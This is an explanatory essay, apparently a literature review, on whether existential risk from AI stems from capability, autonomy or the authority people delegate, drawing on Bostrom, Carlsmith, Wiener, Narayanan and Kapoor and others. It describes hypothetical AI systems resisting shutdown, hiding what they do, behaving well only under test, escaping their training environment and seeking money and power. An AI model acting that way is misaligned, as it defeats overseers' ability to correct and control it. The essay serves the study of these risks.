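# Machine intelligence, autonomy and authority as sources of existential risk

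## Intelligence, autonomy and authority, and how they could matter for human survival

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or suffer some other loss from which it can never recover. The worry that machines could pose such a risk is older than the electronic computer. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) trace it to the novelist Samuel Butler, writing in 1863, and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that machines would eventually "take control". Researchers still disagree about whether the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) would come from how capable the machines become, from the decisions and equipment that people place under machine control, or from the combination.

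In a chat window, a programmer asks a language model why her server is slow. The model suggests deleting some old files, and she decides whether to do it. The same model, without retraining, can also run as an AI agent. Software then calls the model in a loop, gives it tools and feeds the result of each action back to it, so that it plans, acts and reacts over many steps. If the programmer gives the agent her password and turns off the step where it asks for approval, it can delete the wrong files before she has read anything.

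Users of coding agents decide every day whether an agent must ask permission before it acts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two settings of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default at the time, the agent asked the user before it ran a command or modified a file. The other setting, turned on with a single flag, removed all of these permission prompts.

### Four things that can change separately

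Capability is the best a system can do on specified tasks. "Intelligence", in the sense that matters for this debate, means the same thing and doesn't imply consciousness. A developer who switches to a stronger model but keeps the same tools, permissions and approval step changes only the system's capability.

Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The programmer gave the system more autonomy when she switched off the prompts.

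Authority covers the decisions and actions that people or institutions permit a system to take on their behalf. Suppose a shop lets an AI agent refund up to £50, and the manager raises the limit to £5,000. This increases the agent's authority without changing the model, the bank account, or how often a clerk checks the payments.

Access is what the system can reach and change, such as files, accounts, networks or weapons, whether or not it has permission. If an engineer leaves an administrator's password in a folder that the refund agent reads, the agent's access grows even though nobody has given it new permissions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also distinguishes access from permissions. It adds criticality, which is how important the systems the AI interacts with are.

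There is some evidence that autonomy can change separately from intelligence in practice. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, the longest-running Claude Code sessions nearly doubled in length within three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic inferred that better models could not fully explain it, and that existing models could work with more autonomy than users give them. The data cover only the longest sessions of one product, and users may simply have begun to set longer tasks. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* notes that experienced users also stepped in more often, even though they approved fewer individual steps.

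*Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that the levels of autonomy Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 correlate with the levels of generality in the same framework. They correlate because people gain little by letting a weak agent run for hours. If people mostly give wide authority to the systems that perform best, capability and authority rise together in the record, and we cannot tell from an accident involving a capable system with wide authority which of the two mattered.

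The informative cases are therefore the ones where capability and authority come apart.

| | Low authority | High authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | A spelling checker that underlines words | An automatic launch system: a simple program that fires missiles when a sensor reading crosses a threshold |
| **High capability** | A strong model that only gives advice | The same model as an agent that runs a power grid with no approval step |

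The launch system cannot plan or deceive, yet one false reading could lead it to start a nuclear war. This is a problem for any view that puts all the danger in intelligence. The adviser is a decision-support system, which proposes targets or courses of action and leaves the formal decision to a person. Whether it causes harm depends on what that person does with its proposals.

### How much a person still decides

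Writers on weapons describe human involvement by a person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system selects an action and carries it out. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop can watch and intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody does either. Human Rights Watch applied these terms to robotic weapons in a 2012 report, *Losing Humanity*, with one important adjustment: it counted a weapon as effectively out of the loop if the supervision was too limited to mean much. (United States policy has its own names for these categories, which Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) matches to the loop terms.)

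The adjustment applies to office software too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing most of those prompts with automatic checks, and it grants that most of them probably concerned safe, routine commands. The figure therefore does not prove that users are careless, but it does mean that knowing a person is "in the loop" is not enough to know how much they check.

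Three positions are also too few for many purposes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces finer scales back to Sheridan and Verplank, who set out ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the role left to the user. It illustrates all five with the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT, and with the same model, tools and computer.

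| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises texts while the user plans and does the work | Controls the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan that the user edits, then does its share of the tasks | Can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Can pause it and request changes |
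| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a login page or an action the user marked beforehand | Grants or refuses approval |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the finished report | Can read the log and press an emergency off-switch |

This thought experiment reasonably supports the claim that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy. A very capable agent can be at level 1 if it must wait for its user at every turn, and a weak one can run unattended on a narrow task. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the agent's tools and so is similar to access. An agent that can only call a calculator, but runs all day in the background, has high autonomy and low agency.

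Their proposed test of autonomy fits this account less well, because its result depends partly on capability. A tester first runs the agent with no user. If the agent reaches a chosen pass rate on every task, it counts as level 5. If it fails, the tester adds approvals, then consultation, and so on down the scale until the agent passes. A stronger model will pass with less help, so the test measures how much an agent can manage alone, which may differ from how much its developer lets it do alone. The levels also don't rank danger by themselves. Feng and colleagues remark that an agent able to earn money after one simple approval carries about the same risk as one that needs no approval.

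### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's capacity to recover or to direct its own future. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide it into three endpoints, which can overlap:

- Human extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible civilizational collapse: people survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization.
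- Permanent human disempowerment: people survive, possibly in comfort, but they have lost meaningful influence over the future and every realistic way of getting it back.

Some other scholars also count suffering on an astronomical scale as an existential risk. Vold and Harris found only one writer who restricts the term to extinction, so the broad definition is the usual one.

A disaster that people survive and recover from is not an existential risk, even if it kills billions. The concept is meant to single out the loss of everything humanity could still do or become, and survivors who can rebuild keep that future possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential risks by their scope and severity. They threaten nearly all future generations as well as the people now alive, with either death or a permanent and drastic decline. Even a collapse lasting centuries would not qualify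 if the means of recovery survived.

The definition requires strong evidence. Human populations live far apart and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so an argument for extinction has to explain what happens to all of them. Even for nuclear war, Vold and Harris report that experts give a relatively low probability to human extinction, partly because it would more likely come indirectly, through uninhabitable land and years of scarcity, than from the explosions. The automatic launch system in the table could therefore cause the worst event in history without causing an existential catastrophe.

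Sienicki and Sienicki put the point as a sum. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, E the event that humanity reaches at least one of the three endpoints, and Q the probability of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

To use invented numbers, if C had a probability of 10% and Q were 99%, the first term would be 0.1%. Someone who shows that AI could cause a huge disaster has therefore addressed P(C) but still needs an argument about Q. The last term covers endpoints that people reach without such a disaster, especially through gradual disempowerment.

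### Active and passive loss of control

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, whether the systems took control or people gave it to them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition of the term in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as having no clear path to regaining control, while the 2026 edition defines it as regaining control being extremely costly or impossible.

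The 2025 edition explains more fully how this might happen. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for example by obscuring what they are doing or making shutdown difficult. Somebody could instruct a system to do this, but more of the discussion concerns misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that differ from those its developers or users intended.

In passive loss of control, people give up control without any system resisting them. They delegate important decisions to systems that work too fast or too opaquely for real oversight, or they stop checking because they have come to trust the results. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes this more likely. So does competition, since a company or government may delegate more than it would like to keep up with a rival.

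Active loss of control depends heavily on capability, because the system must be able to get around its overseers. Passive loss of control begins when people give a system authority, and they may well give a great deal of it to a system of middling ability that is cheap and usually right. Researchers have studied the passive kind much less, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets it aside in its chapter on loss of control.

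But even for the active kind, the 2026 edition lists three conditions: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that offers access and opportunity. The 2025 edition listed two main factors, future capabilities and their use, and mentioned the deployment environment only as a qualification. The newer list treats human decisions about deployment as a separate condition.

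Losing control of AI systems need not be catastrophic. The 2025 edition compares it to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) is more pessimistic about cases where control cannot be regained. It argues that these would not always lead to extinction, but that whatever future followed would be locked in. How close that comes to permanent disempowerment depends on how much of society the systems run.

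### From ability to power

Sienicki and Sienicki give the most explicit breakdown of what a system needs besides capability to do damage on this scale. In a chapter titled "Why Intelligence Alone Is Not Enough", they express a system's effective power as a function of six things: its cognitive capabilities, its autonomy, the resources it can reach, the authority people delegate to it, its coordination with other systems and institutions, and the surrounding environment, including its controls.

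Under "agency," they compare a model that answers single prompts with the same model in a loop of planning, action and feedback, and conclude that autonomy is a property of the whole deployment. Their "agency" is close to autonomy, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for something closer to access. A model with no tools can still do harm if a well-meaning user follows its mistaken advice.

Resources include computing power, money, data, communications and help from people. Access to a database or an outside service can change what a system accomplishes even if the model stays the same. Operators also tend to widen a system's role over time, so limits that held on the first day may not last unless somebody keeps enforcing them.

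A system with authority can carry out an action instead of only recommending it. This makes the consequences faster and harder to reverse, and it removes a chance for a person to review the action first. Human review helps only if the reviewer has the information, competence and time to judge the action, and can refuse it in practice. A system can also have more influence than its formal authority suggests, because it may have technical access beyond its authorization or may sway the person with the formal right to decide.

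Coordination matters because large effects usually involve many organizations and machines. Several AI systems might act together. They might also fail together without coordinating, because they share a model or its training data. One bad action in a fragile network could also start a cascade that continues after the AI has stopped.

No single one of these factors is necessary for a disaster, and more of one does not always mean more risk. For example, extra resources can allow better monitoring. Besides showing how a system could have effective power, an account of existential harm has to explain why the system would be misused or misbehave, why the safeguards would fail, and why the result would be permanent.

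*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is a conceptual preprint that reports no experiments, estimates no probabilities, and leaves the function for effective power unspecified. This makes it useful for spotting a missing step in an argument. It also makes the formula compatible with almost any view of how much capability and authority each contribute, so no observation could count against it.

### Three answers to judge by evidence

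One answer is that capability matters most, because a capable enough system would obtain access and authority for itself. It would do so because resources, influence and continued operation help with very many goals, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Withholding authority would then at most delay this. If this is right, more capable models should exceed the same permissions more often, or more effectively, than less capable ones.

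Another possibility is that the risk depends mainly on authority. On this view, people create the danger when they connect a system to something that can destroy them and remove the chance to intervene, and the system's test scores make little difference. If so, harm should occur where people have delegated control, and some of the worst cases should involve quite simple machines.

The remaining possibility is that only a system with both high intelligence and wide authority could bring about one of the permanent endpoints. In that case, simple systems with wide authority would cause accidents, some of them terrible, but people would recover from them, and highly intelligent systems with narrow authority would stay within their limits.

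What people should do depends on which of these answers is right. If the danger comes from capability, action is needed while the models are being developed, because rules about their use come too late. If it comes from authority, armed forces, companies and governments can prevent the worst outcomes by refusing to hand over certain decisions, however capable the models become. If it requires both, limiting either one would be enough, provided that the limit holds.

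## The argument that a capable enough system gets authority for itself

People can limit an AI system by withholding passwords, money, network connections and weapons. Those who consider capability the main source of risk argue that these limits only work on weaker systems. They say a more capable system would have a reason to get around the limits, and could do so by persuading someone to grant it access, hiding what it was doing, or breaking in.

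### From clever machines to a reason to seek power

The argument starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) finds the same idea in a 1959 text by Good.

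Good was hopeful about ultraintelligent machines. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people ever need to make, but only if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The usual explanation of why a capable system might not be docile comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The first is the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could excel at all of these while its only final goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

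Bostrom argues that intelligence would not necessarily lead such a system to abandon a pointless goal. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except for any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) similarly argues that a chess system programmed to lose will not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent.

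Bostrom limits the thesis to what is logically possible, so we can't use it to predict which goals developers will actually produce. It implies only that a sufficiently intelligent system need not be benevolent.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate aims are useful for most goals. An agent is more likely to achieve a future goal if it is still running and nobody has changed that goal. It therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown and modification even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to seek money, computing power, better technology and better reasoning. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent changing its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a promise.

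Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Vold and Harris report that he held that any sufficiently advanced AI would have certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom thought "drive" was a misleading word, since people do not have a drive to file their tax returns, although filing them helps with almost everything else they want to do. I think this correction matters for the whole debate, because the thesis predicts that an AI will calculate which means serve its ends, and the result of that calculation can change with the circumstances.

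A small experiment by OpenAI illustrates the basic mechanism. Researchers trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for staying hidden or finding the others. The agents learned to take control of the blocks and ramps in the room, and the hiders even locked away ramps that were useful only to their opponents. Carlsmith, who describes the experiment, cautions that nobody was trying to discourage this behaviour and that it's unclear how much planning was involved.

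Vold and Harris found that writers rarely spell out the full argument, so they reconstructed it:

1. It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over all other forms of intelligence.
2. People may be unable to control a system that has such an advantage over them.
3. A system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals, so an uncontrollable system could have goals that conflict with human values.
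4. AI systems are likely to converge on intermediate goals that are harmful to human interests.
5. It is therefore possible to build AI systems that pose an existential threat.

The argument's conclusion is only that such systems are possible. Access also matters more to the argument than one might expect. Vold and Harris allow that a narrow system might set off an intelligence explosion, but only if it could also change enough in the real world. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that improves by playing games against itself, does not meet that condition.

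In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They argue that because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing in the goals by hand, the systems' goals would almost certainly differ from the intended ones, and that nobody would get a second chance to correct a superintelligent system's goals. Part of the book is a story in which an AI called Sable escapes from its developer's computers and gathers money and human helpers. The story illustrates a route to power but doesn't show how likely each step is.

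### Why limits might not hold

Carlsmith uses the example of Bob, a contractor who cares only about making money for himself, to show that a difference in goals need not cause trouble. Bob's employer pays him for his work and keeps him away from the company bank account, and the law gives him a reason not to steal. But this works only if Bob's abilities are limited. If he is a good enough hacker, he can reach the account even if his contract forbids it, and the law no longer deters him if he is good enough at avoiding detection.

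Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to AI. Even if a developer never releases a system from its closed training environment, the system might get out and gain influence, which he calls "unintentional deployment". His examples of what a system might do include copying itself, obtaining money or computing power, impersonating people, and making people more reliant on it.

Tests before release might not reveal the problem. If a system would be better placed to pursue its goals after release, it has a reason to behave well while its developers are watching. This requires the system to know its situation, so *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists "situational awareness" as a precondition, meaning that some systems will know what they are and be able to tell training from real use.

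Much simpler software has evolved to behave differently when tested. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms replicated, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When Ofria randomised the test inputs, they evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some of them still passed. Selection alone produced this behaviour, without any planning by the organisms, so a system does not need much intelligence to pass a safety test by behaving differently in it.

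Breaking out and staying out are harder, and Carlsmith's account of them depends on the system having particular skills. He considers a system that excels at one kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It would be much less dangerous than a general system, yet about as useful for curing cancer. Developers could also use other AI systems to guard a capable one, so the defences need not be limited to human ability. The contractor example therefore supports the conditional claim that withholding authority fails if a system's skill at getting around limits grows faster than the skill of whoever maintains them.

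If it does fail, the consequences differ from those of an ordinary malfunction. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up. Carlsmith also imagines an AI in charge of an electrical grid that wrongly sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. This may be very harmful, but the system does not try to expand its power or stop engineers from removing it. He finds it hard to see why people would fail to correct such a problem before it became existential. This substantially challenges the view that authority without power-seeking is the main existential danger.

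### Tools, oracles and agents

Building systems that have no goals of their own might avoid all this. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished four designs. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on an open-ended mandate. A tool is more like ordinary software, which does a job without pursuing goals. An oracle, a genie and a sovereign could have much the same capabilities, so those labels mostly describe differences in autonomy and authority.

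Holden Karnofsky, then a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for building AI as a tool in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky thought that far more capable software could work the same way, and that people worried about AI had neglected this option.

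The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing in part that customers will prefer agents to tools. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he takes up the map example and points out that people would rather arrive without driving than receive good advice about the route. He grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift from tools to agents, but expects the commercial pressure to remain.

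The coding agents that companies now sell suggest that the commercial prediction has held up fairly well. But users bought these agents and switched off the permission prompts themselves, which is evidence that people give systems autonomy, not that systems take it.

Branwen also argues that a system may learn to give better advice if it can choose which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. Carlsmith agrees that planning could help with prediction, and he says a system that can only answer questions could be an agent. If he is right, keeping a system as an oracle would not guarantee that it has no goals.

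Carlsmith is cautious about how widely this applies. He thinks people have often wrongly predicted that AI will need the same abilities humans use for a task. Self-driving cars, for instance, manage with little understanding of the wider world. He also describes how several limited systems could together do the strategic planning of a company's chief executive. One generates plans, another forecasts the earnings from each, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. The combined system pursues maximum earnings even though none of its parts has that goal. People could do some of these jobs as a check, but competition would favour removing them once they slowed the process down. Recent proposals for non-agentic AI therefore have to explain what will stop users from combining such systems into agents.

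### Carlsmith's six estimates

Carlsmith turned the argument into six premises about the world by 2070. They concern systems with three properties. Advanced capability means that a system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Agentic planning means that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model is reasonably accurate about the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans in this sense but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board.

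None of the three properties involves permission. Authority comes in only with the later premises, where people decide to deploy the systems. Each estimate below assumes the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
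| Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

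Carlsmith's six original numbers multiply to about 5%, the estimate he published in April 2021. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the six numbers unchanged.

These are one person's judgments, and Carlsmith acknowledges that they are unstable. Using low and high values for each premise, he gets results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he has in mind. He worries that a long chain of premises can push the result down artificially, and that most of the people he discusses the subject with already share his concern. I would use the model to see which premises matter and how they interact, and put very little weight on the overall probability.

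Suppose that strict liability laws made these systems much less attractive, and the chance of strong incentives fell from 80% to 40%. If nothing else changed, the result would halve to about 2.6%. It would probably fall slightly further, because fewer unsafe systems would look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith lowers the third premise from 40% to 35% for this reason in a shorter version of the argument that leaves out the premise about incentives.

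So far the calculation treats human decisions to deploy as a gate that every dangerous system must pass through. Carlsmith says that his estimate is a lower bound for exactly this kind of reason: a system might gain influence without anyone deploying it on purpose. To include this, let *p* be the probability of strong incentives. Let *q* be the probability that, without them, somebody still builds such a system and it gains access without permission, so that the remaining estimates apply as before. Then:

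P = 0.65 × [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*] × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95

If *q* is 0, this is the original calculation. If *q* is 0.5, a number I made up for illustration, halving *p* from 0.8 to 0.4 only reduces the result from 5.8% to 4.5%. If *q* is 1, the result is 6.4% regardless of the incentives to deploy. Claiming that capable systems get authority for themselves amounts to claiming that *q* is close to 1.

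But *q* also includes the chance that somebody builds the system. If people have little incentive to use these systems, they also have little incentive to spend a fortune developing them, which lowers *q*. A high value of *q* is plausible mainly where a laboratory builds dangerous systems for research, or in the hope of using them later. In that case, rules about deployment come too late to prevent a breakout, and safety depends on the laboratory's own security.

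### Objections to the argument

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea of runaway growth. He argues that good ideas tend to become harder to find, and that one slow stage can hold up the whole process however fast the others go. Vold and Harris report related doubts from Yoshua Bengio, who has speculated about a "wall of complexity" that limits every form of intelligence, and from the philosopher David Chalmers, who noted that further improvements might take a system more effort than they are worth.

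These doubts are serious for Good's argument, but less so for Carlsmith's, which does not rely on an intelligence explosion. The systems he describes need only beat the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power. Slow growth would still reduce the risk, since people would have longer to notice smaller failures and respond. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots, which is one reason he does not give his fourth premise a higher probability.

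Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans seek dominance because evolution favoured it, and that AI systems have no such history. This is a good answer to anyone who imagines an AI with a lust for power, but it does not answer Bostrom, who argues that a system might seek resources simply because they help it do something else. Carlsmith identifies a related but better objection, which is that developers may be able to train systems not to seek power, whereas human evolution involved no such effort.

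Another objection is that most people plan well without trying to take over anything. Carlsmith replies that most people are in no position to gain much power without sacrificing too much. Few try to build a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the road to collect a billion-dollar cheque. I find this reply persuasive within limits, but it also means that power-seeking depends partly on opportunity, and people control many of the opportunities a system has.

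The formal arguments for instrumental convergence are weaker than their conclusions often suggest. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask what an agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds a bias towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave more options open later. But keeping options open falls far short of disempowering humanity, and Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe. Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) makes a similar criticism of mathematical results that purport to prove that agents would tend to seek power.

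Developers do not choose goals at random. Carlsmith expects training to select strongly against power-seeking that people can observe, and he accepts that a system might learn never to consider such plans. But he also expects customers to want systems that run factories and companies over long periods, and long-term goals give a system the most reason to stay running. He calls it "a delicate dance" to train a system that understands how power would help it and consistently ignores that fact. Sienicki and Sienicki also treat power-seeking as depending on the system and the constraints around it. On this evidence, instrumental convergence gives developers a good reason to test for power-seeking, but it does not establish that capable systems will seek power by default.

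Finally, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI systems depend on people for energy, chips, raw materials and networks. A superintelligent system would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity. It could do without us only if mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories all ran automatically, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. Each major step towards such an economy would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

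This is a strong argument against sudden extinction but a much weaker one against permanent disempowerment. A system that needs people to keep the power stations running has a reason to keep them alive but no particular reason to leave them in charge. Richards and colleagues consider whether a system could manipulate people into building things for it, and they propose teaching people about AI and developing tools against manipulation, as companies already do against phishing. Whether that would be enough depends on how persuasive the systems become, which researchers can test. The physical barrier would also weaken as companies automated more of the supply chain, and Carlsmith notes that power-seeking systems might find automated infrastructure easier to use than infrastructure that relies on people.

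## The argument that the danger lies in the authority people hand over

Some writers think the danger lies in the authority people give to machines, rather than in machines that seek power, as others fear. A system that already runs the power stations, for example, does not need to break into them. These writers expect people to hand over important decisions voluntarily, often to machines no cleverer than the people they replace, because each handover saves time or money.

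### Speed and competence

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued against the belief that a machine can do only what people put into it, and that they can therefore correct it at any time. Many people had used this belief to dismiss Samuel Butler's warning. Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program that compared the games it had won with those it had lost, and changed how much weight it gave to factors such as captured pieces and mobility. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it, though it was still clumsy in the endgame.

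Wiener's main concern was speed. A machine may work so fast that people understand what it did only after it has finished, even if it is no more intelligent than they are. People need to know when to stop the machine as well as have a way to stop it. Wiener compares people who lack this knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. The owner of an automated bottle factory can switch it off at any time, but he may still go bankrupt if he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

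A bottle factory is not especially fast, so only its relative speed matters. Someone must be able to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it before the damage becomes irreversible.

Wiener also considers a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Its programmers would have to train it on war games, because humanity would probably be gone before they had enough examples of real nuclear war. If the scoring of the games differed from what the country wanted, a machine with permission to launch might win on points in a war that the country did not survive.

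Wiener also saw danger that did not depend on people giving machines authority. He thought that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have ended up directing his master. The philosopher had no formal authority, so this part of the article supports the view that capability can be enough to make a machine dangerous.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett put much less weight on capability. In Edge's *The Singularity* (2015), he argued that alarm about superintelligent machines distracts from the nearer danger of people handing control of civilization to machines that cannot think. Each step toward this makes sense by itself. People use calculators for long sums and leave navigation to GPS. If a diagnostic system proves more reliable than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit.

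Dennett sees nothing wrong with relying on machines if people remember how little the machines understand and keep up their own skills. He thinks both are hard. People have credited programs with too much understanding since Eliza, an early conversation program. They also become helpless when a tool they rely on shuts down. He concludes that the real danger is clueless machines "being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

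The diagnostic system doesn't quite fit that conclusion, because it gets its authority by being better than the doctors. The danger would arise if a hospital also let it decide something it handles badly, such as which patients to send home, and nobody noticed that it was worse at this. Dennett's argument implies that replacing a weak model with a stronger one in the same job should make the world safer, because the stronger model would be competent at more of the tasks people give it. Bostrom's argument implies the opposite, because a stronger model with the wrong goals is harder to contain.

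### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI far more advanced than today's. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, because both transformed society slowly and remained tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for measuring power, the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. A model that scores higher on tests gains power only if somebody gives it more autonomy, authority or access, or if it takes them.

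Most of their evidence concerns how slowly people put new technology to consequential use. They reviewed about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating who will commit a crime. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. Safety is a major reason for the slow adoption. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the diagnosis in old records but was useless for predicting sepsis in a new patient.

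Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforce caution about failures of this kind, and regulators can add restrictions when new problems appear, as financial regulators did after the stock market crash of 2010. Even without regulation, organisations change slowly. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, and they expect controlling it to become a growing share of human work. They later restated their thesis in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, writing that a long causal chain links better AI to its effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy the systems.

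*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay, infers from it that researchers should spend less effort on aligning models and more on the surrounding engineering that prevents accidents and misuse. It also infers that AI will probably not become meaningfully better than people at forecasting world politics or at mass persuasion. The argument depends heavily on the prediction about persuasion, because withholding power from a system would be much harder if it could talk people into almost anything.

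The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, disagrees with nearly all of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT on their own. One study found that 76% of doctors used it in clinical decisions. The group also thinks that only a few adopters matter much: AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. The laboratories need nobody's approval to use their newest models in their own research.

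The point about aggressive adopters is good, but the statistic is weaker evidence than it looks, because a doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan for red flags still chooses the treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Neither figure measures how many decisions people leave to AI systems.

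AI Futures Project also mocks the claim that intelligence is too ill-defined to compare, pointing out that size is hard to define too, yet nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is bigger than a person. This rebuts the complaint about definitions but not the distinction between intelligence and power. The group disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor more deeply about self-improvement, which it expects AI to begin within 2 to 10 years and continue until the models can do most of what the two consider impossible. The dispute then returns to whether a capable enough system can take what people withhold from it.

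The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* questions how much control people would keep even if Narayanan and Kapoor were right. Its author understands Narayanan to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook, and asks what human minds would then be for. The author worries about having misread him, but the question is fair, because people can own and supervise a company while making few of its decisions. Slow adoption gives people more time to respond, though it doesn't ensure that they will.

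### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system ever tries to take it. The paper first explains that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

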